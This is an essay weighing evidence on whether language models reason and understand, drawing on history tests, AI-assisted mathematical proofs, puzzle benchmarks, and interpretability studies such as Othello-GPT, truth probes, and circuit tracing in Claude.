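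Language models have more difficulty with context that isn't on the page. In an earlier test, described in *A Large Language Model Walks Into an Archive*, Blevins had ChatGPT transcribe an 1886 letter announcing a baby's birth. It got almost everything right but misread the name "Delia Etta" as "Selia Etta". The parents had named the baby after the father's sisters, Delia and Henrietta, who had been orphaned with him as children. Blevins knew this from dozens of other letters that ChatGPT didn't have.

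Jason Heppler, who sat on a conference panel with Blevins in 2025, is much more negative. In *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025), he says that models can't understand context or ambiguity and can't create new knowledge. He has questioned models about his own sources and found that they lose track as a conversation goes on. He grants that they are good at transcription and coding and decent at summaries. He also had Claude write an essay on scholarship about the American West, which it did reasonably well in eight minutes. But he considers such essays useless when a model writes them, because he chose the subject of his second book while reading for one of his own. That is a good reason for historians to write their own, but it doesn't count against the quality of Claude's.

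Unsolved historical ciphers test a model on problems whose answers nobody has, which exams and surveys of scholarship can't do. According to *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter written on Napoleon's orders that had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. A wrong key to a long enough cipher normally produces gibberish, so readable text is strong evidence that the solution is right. The model can't have copied these solutions from its training text. Interpreting a decoded letter as evidence about Napoleon's war is a separate task.

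### New mathematics

Mathematics gives a clearer test of whether models can only remix, because experts know which problems are open and can check the answers.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day after several independent checks, which they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside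 Anthropic, also confirmed it with his own computer checks. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Humans contributed less to a result that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted three days later. Their paper gives a method that always finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the least total weight, such as length. The method takes time proportional to the number of links and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to know whether this was possible. According to a blog post that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and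 describe their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

The spanning tree method and Claude's part of the Riemann proof both count as analysis in Devereaux's sense. Most human proofs build on known techniques, so calling these two results remixes of known techniques wouldn't set them apart from human work. And if remixing can settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years, a model that can only remix isn't very limited.

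A better reply for Devereaux is that mathematics suits these systems unusually well. Lean reports when a step in a proof fails, so the model can try again, and developers can reward successful proofs in training. Historians have no such program. These results refute a general claim that language models can't produce anything new, but they are weaker evidence that a model could write an original account of Rome's victories.

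### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known evidence against reasoning models comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

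Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less working, though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. A model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail within five on a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might not have learned general methods.

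Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat for three. The models had scored zero on these puzzles. He also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, models could write it.

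Output limits explain only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks needs roughly 330,000, far more than the 64,000 that Claude could write. But 10 disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles in July 2025. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. But the models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

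In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got a system of language models to complete all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. They asked for one move at a time and had several runs vote on each. The prompt gave the models the strategy, so they didn't have to plan. The result therefore shows that errors in long sequences are avoidable, not that the models had worked out the puzzle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a more relevant result, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. Apple's experiments found real weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but the experiments are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

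### How often models get facts wrong

The error rate of 2026 models depends on what people ask. On the Polish exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.4% of the marks and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.8%, though an answer can lose marks for omissions as well as false statements. Most of the other models did noticeably worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 percentage points.

Models make far more errors on obscure questions, and the number depends largely on how often a model declines to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The models answered without searching the web.

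| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, but the newer one made about a third as many errors because it declined to answer over half the questions. Devereaux thought that noticing one's own ignorance set human minds apart, and Heppler writes that models can't say "I don't know". The newer model often gave that answer, though it still got more questions wrong than right.

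### Reasoning and understanding

If reasoning means using information to reach a correct conclusion that nobody has supplied, then performance is the right evidence for it. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and stringing together likely phrases would almost never produce a proof that passes a program's line-by-line check. By this standard, some language models reason. A network trained by reward still predicts tokens, so a defender of Devereaux who called it the new sort of machine he asked for would be conceding that a token-predicting network can reason if developers train it differently.

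Performance is much weaker evidence about understanding than about reasoning. Someone who agrees with Searle that a perfect conversation could take place without understanding has no reason to change their mind when a model writes a perfect proof. Lean slightly supports their view, since it checks proofs by applying formal rules to symbols, without any concept of a prime number. Devereaux could treat a model's proof as he treats a correct date, as a right answer produced without knowledge.

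Correct answers also don't show how a model reached them. In the Polish exam, a model that ordered documents by their contents would often get the same answer as one that took authorship into account, and only a question where the two methods gave different answers would distinguish them. A reasoning model's written steps may help, but they don't necessarily match what the network computed.

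## Studies of what models represent internally

Different methods can produce the same correct answer, so interpretability researchers look inside the network to find which one it uses. Their experiments can also test Devereaux's claim that a language model holds only relations between words. Neither the training data nor exam results could settle that claim.

### Probes and interventions

When a network reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next layer. In Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, the lists have 4,096 numbers in the smallest version and 8,192 in the largest. Nobody gives these numbers a meaning in advance. To find out whether they carry some fact, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the fact from the activations. A linear probe for dates, for example, computes

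predicted year = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the *a*'s are the activations for a name. The researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit names whose dates they know, and then try the probe on other names.

If the probe does well, the activations contain information about dates, but the network may not use it. Similarly, shoe size predicts how well children read because older children have bigger feet, but it has no effect on their reading. A flexible probe can also learn part of the task itself, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

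An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations partway through the computation to encode a different fact, then let the network finish. If the output changes to match the new fact, those activations helped produce it. Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may put the network in a state that no real text would cause.

### Othello-GPT

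In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3. They did not give the network the board or the rules, or tell it that E3 is next to E4.

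On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game with a particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

A probe of the best layer misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

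Later work corrected one of these early results. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly, because linear probes misread at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work well if they look for the discs of the player whose turn it is, instead of for black and white discs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the test to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

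Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the argument that a network trained only on sequences can't contain a model of the world that produced them. But the world of Othello is tiny and has exact rules. Othello moves also don't express communicative intent, so the experiment doesn't bear on Bender and Koller's argument about meaning.

### Manhattan routes

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a network represents a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

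Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. Another network, trained on random routes, produced valid routes much more often after detours, but the street map they reconstructed from its directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

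In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good internal map in the random-route network. They could read the taxi's current position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network gave the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted an intersection at random.

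They traced the illegal turns to errors in how the network tracked its location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and on long, unfamiliar trips it sometimes confuses one with another. Strengthening the pattern for the correct intersection raised the share of trips with no illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This is evidence of a good map only in the random-route network. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read just 12.7% of intersections to the same standard. That network excelled at its task without a good map, as Vafa and colleagues had said, while the random-route network made mistakes despite having one. A model's performance is therefore not a reliable guide to what it represents.

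The Manhattan networks were trained only on directions. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different lists of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one list and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

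### Planetary orbits

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of later positions had an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) They then gave it some further training to output the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

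F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. A program that searches for formulas found a different one in the network's answers for each sample of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the network received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. A network given 100 earlier positions then encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), much as Kepler had described orbits,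 while one given only two positions encoded Newton's force (R² of about 0.999).

Liu and colleagues regard the ellipses as curve-fitting and the forces as real physical insight. But planets do move in nearly elliptical orbits, and a network that only has to predict positions has little need to compute forces. A test for one world model can therefore miss another that is also accurate. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their experiments don't establish that the networks used either the ellipses or the forces to make predictions.

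Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with Othello. They trained networks further on new questions about the board, such as which half has more black discs. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. The networks had apparently learned distinctions that helped them predict the next move, and did not readily use the whole board to answer a new question.

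### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 37,539 historical figures and 39,585 places around the world through Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. They fitted linear probes to predict the locations of the places and the years in which the figures died, which ranged from 1000 BC to AD 2000. On held-out names, the largest model's probes had an R² of 0.835 for years of death and 0.911 for locations around the world, but only 0.359 for places within New York City, many of them obscure.

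A probe could produce a map that the network doesn't have. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies and place its cities there. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries or centuries when fitting the probes. They scored errors on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error for its places from 0.071 to 0.164, and the probe tended to put them in the right direction but not the right position. Leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, so the evidence is stronger for a timeline than for a map.

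Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a small intervention on a single neuron that tracked release dates in the smallest Llama 2 model. They gave the model the title and creator of a song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19". Varying the neuron's activity changed the decade that the model predicted. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same collections of names to look for curves and surfaces in the smallest model's activations, and recovered structure for both time and space.

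In Devereaux's account, a model can date the start of World War I because "1914" and the name of the war appear near each other in its training text. But Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggest that Llama 2 arranges people in approximate chronological order. It presumably learned this order from word statistics, since texts tend to mention people alongside their contemporaries, but that doesn't mean the network contains only statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test the outbreak of wars, and a rough position on a timeline wouldn't yield the exact year, which the model must store in some other way.

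### True and false statements

Devereaux's stronger objection is that ChatGPT has nothing to check its output against. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined whether language models internally distinguish true statements from false ones, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They subtracted a model's average activations for false statements from its average for true ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. A new statement's position along this direction predicted whether it was true. Shifting the activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true. They concluded that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of such statements linearly.

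It is less clear how well such signals carry over to other kinds of statement. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that earlier truth probes did badly on statements containing "not". Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that separates true from false in general and another that reverses for negated statements. A probe trained only on positive statements mixes the two directions, and training it on both positive and negated statements largely fixes the problem.

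Two papers published in 2025 differ on how well probes for truth work on material unlike their training data. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained to detect errors in one set of questions often failed on another, and concluded that models have no universal signal for truth. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Yuntai Bao and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent truth directions, and that probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering.

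Even a perfect signal of this kind would come from the training text. If nearly everything written about a battle gave the wrong date, the network would probably mark the wrong date as true. Checking an answer against the signal would be like a historian checking it from memory, without a library.

### Steps of reasoning in Claude

Probes look for one fact at a time, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole chains of computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", units of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or rhyming with "it". They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their explanation by intervening in the original model.

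When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the state as an intermediate step rather than relying only on a memorised answer, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed.

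Another experiment helps show whether such features represent words or something more general. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found many of the same features active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Features that work the same way in all three languages can't just record which English words appear together.

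The model also planned some words in advance when it wrote rhyming couplets, even though it outputs one token at a time. Features for a possible final word of the second line, such as "rabbit", were often active before the model began that line. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a different planned final word in 25 poems, the model wrote a line ending in that word 70% of the time.

### Familiar names and invented facts

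Devereaux thought that people, unlike ChatGPT, notice when they don't know something. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude that partly provides this ability. Features that lead to an answer like "I can't find a record of that" are active by default. When a name is familiar, other features suppress them. Claude therefore answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, Claude made up a sport for him.

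The same mechanism can cause errors without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the familiarity features had activated for Karpathy, although the model evidently couldn't name one of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

This complicates Devereaux's view that nothing has gone wrong inside a program that invents a source. His view fits a model that has only been pretrained, and Claude, run without the format of a conversation, did invent a sport for Batkin. But later training had added a mechanism that prevents some inventions, and it failed in Karpathy's case. The mechanism is crude because it responds to whether a name is familiar, not to whether the model has the answer. The explanation is also incomplete, because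 switching on the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

A model's own account of its method can be wrong too. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimated that the sum was near 92 and, in parallel, worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. It combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and its explanation probably imitates those in its training text.

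The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Claude did not need to have seen that citation to complete it.

### The limits of these methods

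These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model is imperfect and doesn't explain what determines which earlier tokens the network uses. The examples show that Claude sometimes computes answers in intermediate steps, but not how often it does.

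Negative results are also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have missed the features involved. And the two-step answer about Dallas is far simpler than the proofs that models found in 2026.

### Reference and minds

Beckmann and colleagues take two conditions for representing a world from the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Iwan Williams. The structure of the representation has to match the structure of what it represents, and the system has to use that match. The random-route network plausibly meets both conditions for Manhattan. But so does a satnav, which has a better map and uses it more reliably, and hardly anyone thinks a satnav has a mind.

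Matching structure doesn't settle what a representation refers to. Suppose Othello-GPT's training data had come from a grid of lamps that switch between two colours by the rules of Othello. The lists of moves could have been identical, and so could the network. Nothing inside the network would make its representation one of discs rather than lamps. If a language model's "Texas" refers to Texas, this may be because the word reached the model from people who had dealings with the place, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue, and a probe can't detect that history.

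Searle could accept every experiment described here. The interventions show that internal states play certain causal roles, but he denies that a program could understand merely by having states with the right causal roles. For a functionalist, the same experiments are evidence of understanding, but none of them tested the full role of a belief. People also revise their beliefs in response to new evidence and apply them to new questions. The Othello networks did poorly when Vafa and colleagues gave them new questions about the board, though those networks were small and trained only on Othello.
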